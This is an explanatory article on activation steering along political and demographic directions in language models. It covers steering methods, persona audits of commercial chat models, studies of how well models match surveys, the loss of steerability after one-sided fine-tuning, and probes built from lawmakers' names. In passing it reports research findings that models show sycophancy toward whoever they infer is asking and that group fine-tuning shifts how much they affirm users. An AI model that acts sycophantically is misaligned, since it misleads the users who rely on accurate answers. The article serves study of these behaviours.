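# Activation steering along ideological and demographic directions in language models

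## What activation steering is and what it is asked to diagnose

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording its instructions. While the model generates text, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal state to make the text more affectionate, for example, or to make the model more likely to refuse requests. Researchers have since tried the same with political ideology, party, age and culture. They want to control the model's output, and also to learn why a model that can write about almost anyone so often fails to answer like a particular kind of person.

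The models are trained in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which predicts the next word. Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and answers in a certain manner. Someone who wants to simulate a survey can give a chat model a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a particular person or as a member of a group, such as a conservative or an 80-year-old voter. Chat models often do this badly, giving answers that stay close to their default views or turn into caricature.

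A model that fails to answer as a conservative voter when prompted may lack the knowledge to represent that voter (a missing capability), or it may have the knowledge but be unlikely to use it because of post-training (a trained disposition). The two look the same in the transcript of a failed survey, but a developer would need better data to fix the first and different post-training to fix the second. Steering seems to offer a way to tell them apart because it bypasses the instruction. However, if an added vector brings out conservative answers that the prompt did not, it takes a further argument to show that the model already had the knowledge.

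Steering requires access to a model's internal activations, which companies that sell the use of their models generally do not provide. The experiments on political and demographic views therefore use open models, mostly with 7 to 24 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). These experiments are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

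A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. The vector has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in some of the first steering experiments, and several thousand in the models that researchers steer now. Each vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta). An activation is the vector that the model computes for a given token at a given layer.

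Each layer reads the running vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. This running vector is the residual stream. Two kinds of component write to it: attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Leaving out some details, the vector $h$ after layer $l$ becomes

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \sum_{k} Q_k\, a_k + m_l$$

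where $a_k$ is the small vector that head $k$ produces, $Q_k$ is a matrix that maps it back to the size of the stream, and $m_l$ is the contribution of the feed-forward block. After the last layer the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

Every layer adds to the stream, so a vector inserted at layer 14 remains a term in the sum that layer 15 and later layers receive as input. A researcher can intervene on the stream as a whole or on the output $a_k$ of selected heads. Targeting selected heads is more precise, since many heads have nothing to do with the property at issue.

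Changing a model's activations in this way could easily produce gibberish, but often it does not. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many concepts people would recognise correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that these directions are roughly the same whatever the text is about. If "liberal versus conservative" is such a direction, more conservative texts will sit further along it, whether they are about taxes or guns, and a push along it should make a text on either subject more conservative. The hypothesis is an approximation. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to find a direction that separates true from false answers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A second classifier, restricted to directions at right angles to that one, still did better than chance, so truth occupied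 more than one direction in that model.

### Two ways to find a direction

Both standard methods start from two contrasting sets of texts, for instance statements by conservatives and statements by liberals. The researcher runs the texts through the model and records the activations at one layer. The simpler method subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad \bar{h}_{S} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x)$$

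Here $h(x)$ is the activation for a text $x$, and $\bar{h}_{S}$ is the average activation over the $|S|$ texts in a set $S$. One set contains the texts with the property, and the other contains those without it. The difference of means points from the centre of one group's activations to the centre of the other's.

The alternative is a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict the label from the activation. For two classes it computes

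$$p(\text{conservative} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the predictions fit the labels as well as they can. The weight vector $w$ is then a direction: moving an activation along it raises the predicted probability fastest. Neither method needs much data. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sets the two side by side, and computes each from 50 positive and 50 negative samples.

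The two directions usually differ. This matters for interpreting the later experiments, because a probe that predicts ideology very well may not provide a good steering vector. A probe can use whatever separates the classes most cleanly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows a case in which the two sets of activations overlap heavily along the line between their means, but a linear classifier still separates them rather well.

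Li and colleagues compared the two directions as steering vectors on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Unsteered, LLaMA scored 30.5 per cent on a measure that combines truthfulness and informativeness. A random direction raised the score to 31.2, the probe's weights to 34.8 and the difference of means to 42.3. But they tuned the strength separately for each direction, and the difference of means changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than the probe did, so some of its advantage might have come from stronger steering.

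Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, removed that advantage by comparing directions at a fixed disturbance to neutral text. They built a continuous family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ describes how widely the texts scatter within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction suited to probing, which discounts the dimensions where texts of the same class vary a lot; as $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means. Across three chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, two concepts and ten depths, the best steering directions lay at least as far towards the difference of means as the best probing directions in 59 of 60 combinations. The concepts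 were truthfulness and sentiment, so for political directions the result is a reasonable expectation that someone still has to check.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering itself is one line of arithmetic. At the chosen layer, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The steering coefficient $\alpha$ sets how strongly, and with which sign, the direction enters. With $v$ pointing from liberal to conservative, a positive $\alpha$ should make the output more conservative and a negative one more liberal. A current set-up, in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), scales $v$ to length one and adds $\alpha v$ at every token position at a middle layer. The model always picks its most probable next token, so chance plays no part in the output, and a run with $\alpha = 0$ serves as the control.

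Coefficients from different experiments are not comparable. Some researchers use the raw difference of means as $v$, others use a unit vector, and Li and colleagues measured their push in standard deviations of the activations along the direction. The size of activations also differs between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, the average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Google's Gemma 3 12B. A push of length 5 would therefore be drastic in Llama but have almost no effect in Gemma.

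Ablation of a direction is the complementary operation. It removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone. With $u$ for the direction scaled to length one,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

The projection of the activation $h$ on the direction $u$ is $h \cdot u$, a single number that gives the activation's position along that direction. If ablating the direction stops a model from expressing a property, the model was probably relying on that direction. Successful steering shows only that the direction is enough to produce the property.

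In an invented two-dimensional example, the average activation is $(3, 1)$ for liberal texts and $(1, 3)$ for conservative texts. Subtracting the liberal mean from the conservative mean gives $(-2, 2)$, and dividing that by its length, 2.828, gives the unit direction $u = (-0.707, 0.707)$. The liberal mean's projection onto $u$ is $-1.414$, and the conservative mean's is $1.414$. Steering then adds $2u$ to an activation $h = (2, 1)$, which leans liberal. In this example, an unrelated property, such as formality of tone, runs along the second axis, $(0, 1)$.

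| | Activation | Projection on $u$ (ideology) | Projection on $(0,1)$ (formality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 1) | −0.707 | 1 |
| After adding $2u$ | (0.586, 2.414) | 1.293 | 2.414 |
| After ablating $u$ | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 1.5 |

The steering moved the activation close to the conservative mean along $u$, as intended. It also made the text more than twice as formal by this measure, because $u$ is not perpendicular to the formality direction. A push of length $\alpha$ along $u$ changes every other property by $\alpha$ times the cosine of the angle between $u$ and that property's direction, here $2 \times 0.707 = 1.414$. Any such unintended change is a side effect.

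A researcher could subtract the vector's formality component first, but this would also weaken the steering. Two units along the resulting direction, $(-1, 0)$, raise the projection on $u$ by 1.414 instead of 2.

Such overlaps arise because a difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets of texts, even those unrelated to ideology. In the example, the conservative texts also scored higher on the second axis than the liberal ones. Real activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for directions that don't overlap. But properties that occur together in the training texts may still share a direction. The layers after the insertion are also nonlinear, so even adding a vector at right angles to a property's direction can affect that property.

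### Where the method came from

Earlier methods ran a separate optimisation to find each steering vector. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that a vector could instead be computed by subtraction. They ran GPT-2-XL on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the model's activations while it continued another prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, over 90 per cent of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 per cent without it. Using "Love" without subtracting "Hate" worked less well.

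A direction computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters, so subtracting one from the other cancelled out the topic and wording and left mostly the choice. They added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. In their tests, the vectors also worked on free text, but *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) cites later work that found limited transfer.

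Contrasting pairs presuppose an opposite. Conservative has an obvious one, but it is hard to say what the opposite of being elderly, or of being Korean, would be for this purpose. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, needed only texts with the property and a sample of general text:

$$v = \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{general}}$$

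The subtraction matters because activations share a large offset from zero in one direction, and that offset makes up much of an average taken over the target texts alone. Jorgensen and colleagues looked up the words closest to the uncentred averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. The top five were the same for all three genres and included "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, the closest words included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy and "victorious" for sports.

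Turner and colleagues conjectured that activation additions might reach properties that prompts cannot. They also observed that if existing training makes a goal or property improbable without removing it from the model, steering might get around that training. This is essentially the idea of a trained disposition, though they did not use the term. They could not test it on GPT-2-XL, because that is a base model with no post-training to get around.

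Panickssery and colleagues combined their steering vectors with system prompts in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, a model trained to follow instructions. The prompts told the model to show or avoid a behaviour, and the researchers recorded the average probability it gave to the answer that matched the behaviour. For hallucination, this was 0.54 with no prompt, 0.52 with a prompt asking for the behaviour, and 0.78 with the vector alone. For myopic reward, a preference for smaller but earlier gains, the prompt did better than the vector, 0.81 against 0.66. Adding the vector to the prompt that asked for the behaviour raised the score for five of the seven behaviours and lowered it slightly for sycophancy and refusal. As early as 2023, then, steering could move a chat model in some cases where an instruction did not, but this was not a general rule. Panickssery and colleagues also had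 to keep the steering coefficients small, because larger ones made the model's free text worse.

### Displacement and fidelity

A behaviour such as refusal can be scored by how much of it a model shows. The views of a real group of people are harder to score, because a model can overshoot what the group actually thinks. Displacement is how far the expressed views move in the requested direction, and fidelity is how closely the resulting answers match the real group's.

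Suppose 40 per cent of conservatives in a survey say the government should do more about climate change, and a chat model gives that answer 90 per cent of the time. A moderate steering coefficient lowers the model's figure to 45 per cent, and doubling the coefficient lowers it to 10 per cent. The stronger setting produces more displacement, 80 points against 45, but has worse fidelity because it misses the survey figure by 30 points instead of 5. A researcher who measured only displacement would choose the stronger setting and get a less accurate simulation of conservatives.

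Researchers use the word steerability for how well a model expresses a perspective on request, whether through a prompt, a vector or further training. They have measured it both as displacement, meaning how far the model's answers move, and as fidelity, meaning how closely they match the answers of the people the model is supposed to represent. Displacement is much easier to measure because it requires only the model's answers before and after steering. Fidelity requires survey data from those people for each question, preferably including the spread of their answers as well as the average. A model that always gave the typical conservative answer would match the group's most common view but miss all the disagreement within it.

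## How far prompts move a chat model's views, and what post-training takes away

Steering is most useful where prompting fails. Prompts can easily shift a chat model's political views. A system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation, can move a commercial model from the left of the political spectrum almost to the right-hand end. It is much harder to get the same kind of model to answer as an actual group of people would.

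### Twelve personas and seven commercial models

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a system prompt moves a model's answers to a political questionnaire. In May 2026 the researchers gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, 70 statements like those in the online Political Compass quiz. The models rated each statement on a five-label scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers converted the answers into positions between 0 and 100 on several axes, chiefly an economic axis from left to market and a social one from progress to tradition. Each model completed the questionnaire ten times without a persona and ten times under each of 12 personas, for a total of 63,700 answers.

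The personas were paragraphs of 70 to 250 words that told the model what it believed. They came in four families (economic left, economic right, authoritarian and libertarian), each at three strengths. The most radical economic-left persona described all wealth as structural theft and collective ownership as the only moral basis for production.

To compare the influence of the persona with that of the model, Bućan and colleagues divided up the variance of the scores. The share that belongs to the persona is

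$$\eta_{\text{persona}} = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\bar{y}_c - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a single score, $\bar{y}$ is the average of all scores, and $\bar{y}_c$ is the average of the $n_c$ scores under persona $c$. The persona accounted for 88 per cent of the variance on the economic axis and 93 per cent on the social axis. Which of the seven models was answering accounted for 2.5 and 0.7 per cent.

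The high figures arise partly because Bućan and colleagues, as they acknowledge, chose personas that span the whole ideological range. Twelve mild personas would have explained less of the variance. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, audited 26 models with three political questionnaires. They varied the wording of the test and kept the persona fixed, and by Bućan and colleagues' account the identity of the model then explained more than 90 per cent of the variance. The low share for model identity in the persona audit is more informative, because a model that refused to adopt the personas, or kept its default views under all of them, would have raised it, and none of the seven models did either.

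On average, the strongest right-wing persona moved the models 52 points from their default positions, and the strongest left-wing persona moved them 38. Six of the seven models started left of centre, so they had further to travel to the right. They finished about 8 points from the left end of the economic axis under the left-wing persona and about 11 points from the right end under the right-wing one, so the larger shift does not show that they follow right-wing personas more readily. An earlier persona study, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), put 200,000 synthetic personas through the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. Bućan and colleagues summarise it as finding a stronger response to right-authoritarian cues than to left-libertarian ones. A default left of centre could produce that asymmetry even if the models followed both kinds of cue equally.

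Five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers on the economic axis under the most radical left-wing persona than under the next milder one. A further test used personas that combined an economic position with a social one. All seven models matched the familiar combinations (left and progressive, right and traditional) more closely than the mixed ones, by 6 to 13 points. They would therefore distort a simulated voter who favours both redistribution and traditional morality.

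Personas that specified only economics and government also shifted answers about social tradition, and the authoritarian-right persona moved every model to the traditional side. In that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite stayed fairly close to their default positions whatever combination the persona described. Some of the shift on social tradition may come from the questionnaire, whose items can tie one axis to another.

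Prompt changes much smaller than a persona can shift a model's stated position. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared answers to questions that used one side's contested term with answers to questions that used the other side's. Averaged over ten models, the effect was largest for questions about Gaza. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) kept the questions the same but added a line before them presenting the person asking as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. It concluded that these audits capture sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, toward whoever the model infers is asking. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found that prompt phrasing and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) both changed Political Compass scores significantly.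 Fine-tuning on politically rich text shifted the scores no differently than fine-tuning on neutral text.

The persona audit is good evidence that chat models follow ideological instructions, but it gives little evidence of what they have learned about any group, because the persona supplied the ideology. If the prompt includes the claim that all wealth is theft, a model can derive an answer about taxes from that claim without having learned how socialists answer surveys.

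### Moving towards a group without matching it

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues established the usual test of fidelity in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared models' answers to Pew Research Center questions with those of American demographic groups. Later researchers have applied the method to other countries and newer models.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) prompted OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to answer eight policy questions as each of 640 synthetic South Korean citizens. The profiles were balanced by sex, age, education and region, and each included a short life story. For each question, the model chose between two positions. The percentages in each demographic group differed from those in two national surveys by an average of 29 percentage points.

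The simulated citizens also got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group more favourable to a position than another, the personas matched the direction 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times. Many of the real differences were small, and sampling error could have reversed some of them. But in the 39 comparisons where the real groups differed by more than 5 points, the personas did no better, with 14 matches and 19 reversals. For example, personas aged 60 and over were the least likely of all age groups to say that environmental policy should rely on stronger penalties rather than voluntary effort, at 32 per cent. In the survey, 53 per cent of people that age chose penalties, slightly more than the 49 per cent among people aged 19 to 29.

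These failures are compatible with the large movements in the persona audit, because Bućan and colleagues measured how far personas moved a model's answers, and Jang and colleagues measured how closely the answers matched those of real people. On a Korean question about climate technology, the model chose the first position every time without a persona and 12 per cent of the time with the full personas, compared with 51 per cent in the human survey. The personas therefore moved the answer by 88 percentage points but reduced the error only from 49 points to 39.

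Across all eight questions, the average error was 41 points with no persona and 39 when the prompt said only that the model was a Korean citizen. Adding sex, age, education and region lowered it to 30, but adding the life story did not reduce it further, leaving it at 31. The other five models that Jang and colleagues tried were no better at matching group differences, and an American version of the test showed the same kind of mismatch.

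The personas were also too uniform. With the original survey questions, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real respondents who matched on all four.

Many uses of a survey require more than correct percentages for each question, because opinions on different questions are correlated. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce those correlations, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, among them liberals, conservatives, Germans and older people. They averaged each group's human answers to each question, then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across the groups. They did the same with simulated answers and compared the two tables of correlations.

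The simulated answers came from phi-3, an open Microsoft model, with persona prompts, and from OpinionGPT, a set of models fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. OpinionGPT came closer to the human answers on individual questions, while persona prompting was marginally better at matching the correlations between answers. Neither reproduced the human pattern of correlations. With ten groups, each correlation is calculated from only ten pairs of averages, so the small advantage for prompting is weak evidence. The more useful result is that a method can improve individual answers without reproducing the correlations between them.

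Fine-tuning on a group's own survey answers is a more direct remedy. (Another is to use vectors for demographic groups, covered in their own section below.) In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 American groups, such as Republicans, women and people on low incomes. For each group they tried a one-line persona and two kinds of fine-tuning on stances taken from Pew data. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the unadapted models chose the target group's answer 29.1 per cent of the time. The persona raised this to 30.2 per cent, and the better fine-tuning method raised it to 40.6 per cent.

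But the adaptation also changed how the models treated their users. Zhao and colleagues gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided against the author. Another model rated how strongly each reply affirmed the post's author. Fine-tuning on Democrats' answers raised this affirmation in three of the four models, and fine-tuning on Republicans' answers lowered it in all four. The Democrat-tuned models were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Adapting a model to a group can therefore raise sycophancy by one measure while lowering it by another, and averaging the seven measures hid at least half of the change.

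Some of this may not be sycophancy, because a model that has learned a group's views on family obligation will judge a family quarrel differently no matter who asks. The one-line persona also shifted these measures, though it barely improved the match with the group's opinions.

### Training a model towards one side

None of these comparisons shows whether a prompted model fails to match the group's views because it lacks the ability or because training disposed it to answer differently. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) took models that could follow instructions from either side of a disagreement, trained them towards one side, and examined how this affected their responses to instructions from the other.

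Dierking and colleagues used a benchmark of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural difference, such as individualism against collectivism. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and the answer reflects how comfortable a person is with uncertainty. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, giving 12 runs per model. They kept more than half of the questions for testing, including every question about work and family.

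The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the desired answers, on all three models: GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also tried two methods that learn from preferences between answers. On Llama, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model learns the preferences and then scores answers during training. On GPT-4.1 mini, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a reward model.

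There is a mathematical reason to expect a preference-trained model to become one-sided. RLHF and DPO both reward preferred answers while penalising departures from the original model. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same question, the ideal result of that trade-off is

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)}\; e^{\beta\,(r_1 - r_2)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the original model's probabilities, $\pi$ the trained model's, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards. The number $\beta$ grows as the penalty gets weaker. If an answer earns only 0.1 more reward than its rival and $\beta$ is 50, even odds become 148 to 1. A modest majority among the people who supply the preferences can thus turn into near-unanimity in the model. Dierking and colleagues saw this when they simulated annotators who were split 75 to 25. Under the strongest pressure,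 Llama chose the majority's side on 93 per cent of questions, about the same as with unanimous annotators (92 per cent). With a 55 to 45 split, it did so on 70 per cent.

They measured three things at intervals during training:

- The default is the share of questions on which the model prefers the trained side when the prompt does not ask for a perspective.
- In-context steerability, meaning steerability by prompt, is the share on which the model follows an instruction to answer from either side. A question counts only if the model complies in both directions.
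- Recognition is the share on which the model can identify which answer expresses a described perspective, again for both sides.

A model that chose at random would pass about a quarter of the questions on both steerability and recognition, while one that always picked the trained side would pass none.

Supervised fine-tuning almost eliminated Llama's steerability, which fell from 88 per cent to 27 per cent after 48 training steps and to 0.9 per cent by the end, while the default reached 100 per cent. The figures were nearly the same for work and family questions, which were not in the training data. The model kept choosing the trained side even when instructed to choose the opposing one.

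The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. Another model rated these answers from 1 to 7, with 7 for full agreement with the requested side and 4 for neutral. When told to argue for the side that training opposed, Llama averaged 6.28 before training and 5.12 at the end, so it still leaned towards that side. But the same trained model almost never picked that side's answer from a list of two. Most of the collapse was therefore in how the model chose between supplied options, and it kept much of its ability to express the other view.

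A strong default did not always reduce steerability. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini developed a nearly complete default at every level of pressure, but its steerability stayed above 80 per cent at the weakest level and fell below 25 per cent at the strongest. The RLHF results are harder to interpret. After RLHF, Llama often put less than half of its probability on the two answer letters, which makes its multiple-choice scores less reliable. In free text, the models trained under the weakest pressure ended up the least steerable, the reverse of the DPO pattern.

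### What recognition tuning restored

Dierking and colleagues found that when a model failed to follow a perspective, it usually also failed to recognise the matching answer. To test the connection, they trained the collapsed Llama models further on recognition questions alone. This recognition tuning showed the models which answer matched each side but never instructed them to adopt a side.

They also repeated the supervised fine-tuning and the recognition tuning on 719 political questions from Pew surveys, chosen because most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. The table gives the percentages on held-out questions. The default starts at 50% because each figure is an average over runs towards opposite sides.

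| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural questions: default on trained side | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Cultural questions: recognition | 76 | 11 | 94 |
| Cultural questions: steerability | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Political questions: default on trained side | 50 | 93 | 90 |
| Political questions: recognition | 13 | 33 | 64 |
| Political questions: steerability | 46 | 31 | 66 |

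On the cultural questions, recognition tuning fully restored steerability and left most of the trained default in place. It worked after a few updates and carried over to work and family questions. Free-text steerability also recovered, reaching 6.63 compared with 6.28 before any training. Two of the 12 runs lost more of the default than the others, with the default falling to 74 per cent in one and 35 per cent in the other. The tuning also damaged some of the models' writing. On average, 13 per cent of free-text answers were unusable, and in one run 79 per cent were.

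This looks much more like a trained disposition than a missing capability. The models could represent both sides before the one-sided training, they could still argue for the opposing side afterwards, and brief training on a related task restored the multiple-choice behaviour. The recognition score of 11 per cent also fits this explanation. It was well below chance, which suggests that the models were picking the trained side's answer out of habit, even when asked only which answer matched a description. But the recognition test uses the same two-option format as the training, so it can't cleanly separate lost knowledge from an overlearned response.

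However, recognition tuning gave the models correct answers for both sides, so it may have taught them something new as well as helping them use what they already knew. Recognition ended at 94 per cent, compared with 76 per cent before any of the training. The recognition and steering prompts also had similar wording, and Dierking and colleagues caution that some of the recovery may be transfer between two closely related tasks.

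The political questions weaken the case for a trained disposition. Before training, the model gave the liberal group's answer 82 per cent of the time and could be steered both ways on 46 per cent of the questions. One-sided training lowered this steerability to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent, so a loss of recognition cannot explain the fall. Recognition tuning raised steerability to 66 per cent, well above the original 46.

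On a third of the political questions, tuning did not bring out the views of very conservative Republicans or very liberal Democrats. The model may not know what these groups think on those questions, or the tuning may have been too short or too narrow to reveal that it does. Both explanations can be true of the same model, for different questions. Whether recovered behaviour can ever show which one is right is a harder problem, discussed after the steering results.

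Commercial post-training differs from this experiment in ways that could make the loss of steerability smaller or larger. It combines many objectives and normally includes practice in following instructions, which may protect steerability. The researchers trained on one value at a time, used only multiple-choice questions, and ran each configuration once. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished chat model, so for that model they measured the effect of more training on top of OpenAI's own. The seven models in the persona audit had all been through full commercial post-training, and they still moved most of the way across the political scale when a prompt spelled out an ideology.

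Outsiders can't compare commercial models before and after post-training, so they don't know how it affected the models' ability to match real groups. Researchers can make that comparison with open models whose developers release both versions. Dierking and colleagues cite a study by Sorensen and others that did so and found the instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks. Those models had gone through ordinary mixed post-training, so the comparison shows a loss of steerability under realistic conditions but doesn't show which part of the training caused it.

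## A liberal–conservative direction learned from the names of US lawmakers

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a liberal–conservative direction in three open chat models and used it to steer the models' essays on issues such as abortion and immigration. They learned the direction from little more than a list of politicians' names. The models were Llama 2 Chat, Mistral Instruct and Vicuna, all from 2023 and with 7 billion parameters each. Vicuna is fine-tuned from Llama 2, so the three models come from only two families.

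### Scoring lawmakers by their votes

A probe needs a label to predict, and ideology has no obvious unit, so Kim and colleagues used DW-NOMINATE, a standard political science scale that places members of the US Congress according to their recorded votes. According to *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026), the scale's premise is that lawmakers who consistently vote together are probably closer in ideology than those who rarely agree. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal gave each lawmaker a point in a two-dimensional space and chose the points that best reproduced the votes. In this kind of model, lawmakers tend to vote for the bill or the status quo, whichever is closer to their own point.

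The first dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). It accounts for 83 per cent of the variation in congressional votes, according to a figure cited in Kim and colleagues' conference slides. The second dimension captures divisions, such as region and race, that mattered more in some periods than others. The probes do not use it.

These scores describe how professional politicians vote. Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, notes the criticism that the scores may miss populism and the more mixed beliefs of the general public. The scores also correlate strongly with party, which makes the probe results harder to interpret.

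### One probe for each attention head

The researchers used the names of the president and everyone who served in the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), including delegates and mid-term replacements, for 552 people in total. They asked the model to generate a statement by each politician and began its reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at the end of this prompt, before the model wrote the rest. The prompts differed only in the name, so any difference in the activations came from the name.

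Each model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads in each, or 1,024 heads in all. For every token, a head produces a vector of 128 numbers. Kim and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each head by ridge regression, which chooses the weights

$$\hat\theta_k = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - \theta\cdot a_k^{(i)}\right)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the DW-NOMINATE score of lawmaker $i$, $a_k^{(i)}$ is the output of head $k$ for the prompt naming that lawmaker, and $N$ is the number of lawmakers in the training set. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, so that the probe does not fit accidents of the sample. This was a real danger, because each probe had 128 weights and only about 276 lawmakers to learn from. With no penalty, the best head in Llama 2 scored 0.818 on the test described next; with $\lambda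 = 1$ it scored 0.854.

For that test, the researchers split the lawmakers at random into two halves, trained on one half, predicted the scores of the other, and then swapped the halves. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the real order and 0 when the two are unrelated. The best heads reached 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Many heads in the middle layers (roughly layers 10 to 20) came close to 0.8. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the figures slightly, to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885.

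Kim and colleagues also found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Nourji repeated the experiment and again got 0.854 for Llama 2, along with 0.881 for the newer Llama 3.1 8B and 0.833 for Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 7B.

With a thousand probes, some are likely to correlate with the scores by chance. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, and the correlation fell to about 0.15, roughly what chance would give the best of a thousand attention heads. They also replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, which can learn curved relationships. The best of these scored 0.855 in Llama 2, 0.838 in Mistral and 0.872 in Vicuna, barely better than the linear probes. This fits the hypothesis that ideology lies along a straight line in activation space, although a few hundred lawmakers provide little data for learning a curve.

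### How much of the correlation is party

A correlation of 0.85 sounds like a fine-grained ranking from the most liberal lawmaker to the most conservative. Party alone could produce most of it. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and every Democrat scores below every Republican, which is close to the truth for recent Congresses. If the ranks run from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12. The average ranks of the two parties are 1/4 and 3/4, and the variance of those averages is 1/16. A probe that gave all Democrats one value and all Republicans another would therefore reach a rank correlation of

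$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1/16}{1/12}} = \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.866$$

which is slightly higher than the best single head in any of the three models.

The actual probes give each lawmaker a different value. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would have an expected correlation of 0.75. To reach 0.854, it would need a rank correlation of about 0.42 within each party. The heads therefore seem to carry some information about which lawmakers are more moderate, but much less than one would infer from the overall correlation. Kim and colleagues do not report correlations within parties, which would have shown how much.

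The same doubt applies to another check in the paper. The researchers replaced each score $y$ with $\sin(10y)$, which scrambles the order, and the best heads still reached about 0.55. But the scrambling leaves much of the gap between the parties in place, since a typical Democrat at −0.4 moves to 0.76 and a Republican at 0.4 moves to −0.76.

### Whether the models had memorised the scores

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, and the models may well have seen them during pre-training. A probe might then be reading out each lawmaker's memorised score, which would reveal nothing general about ideology. Testing on held-out lawmakers does not rule this out, because the model could have memorised their scores too.

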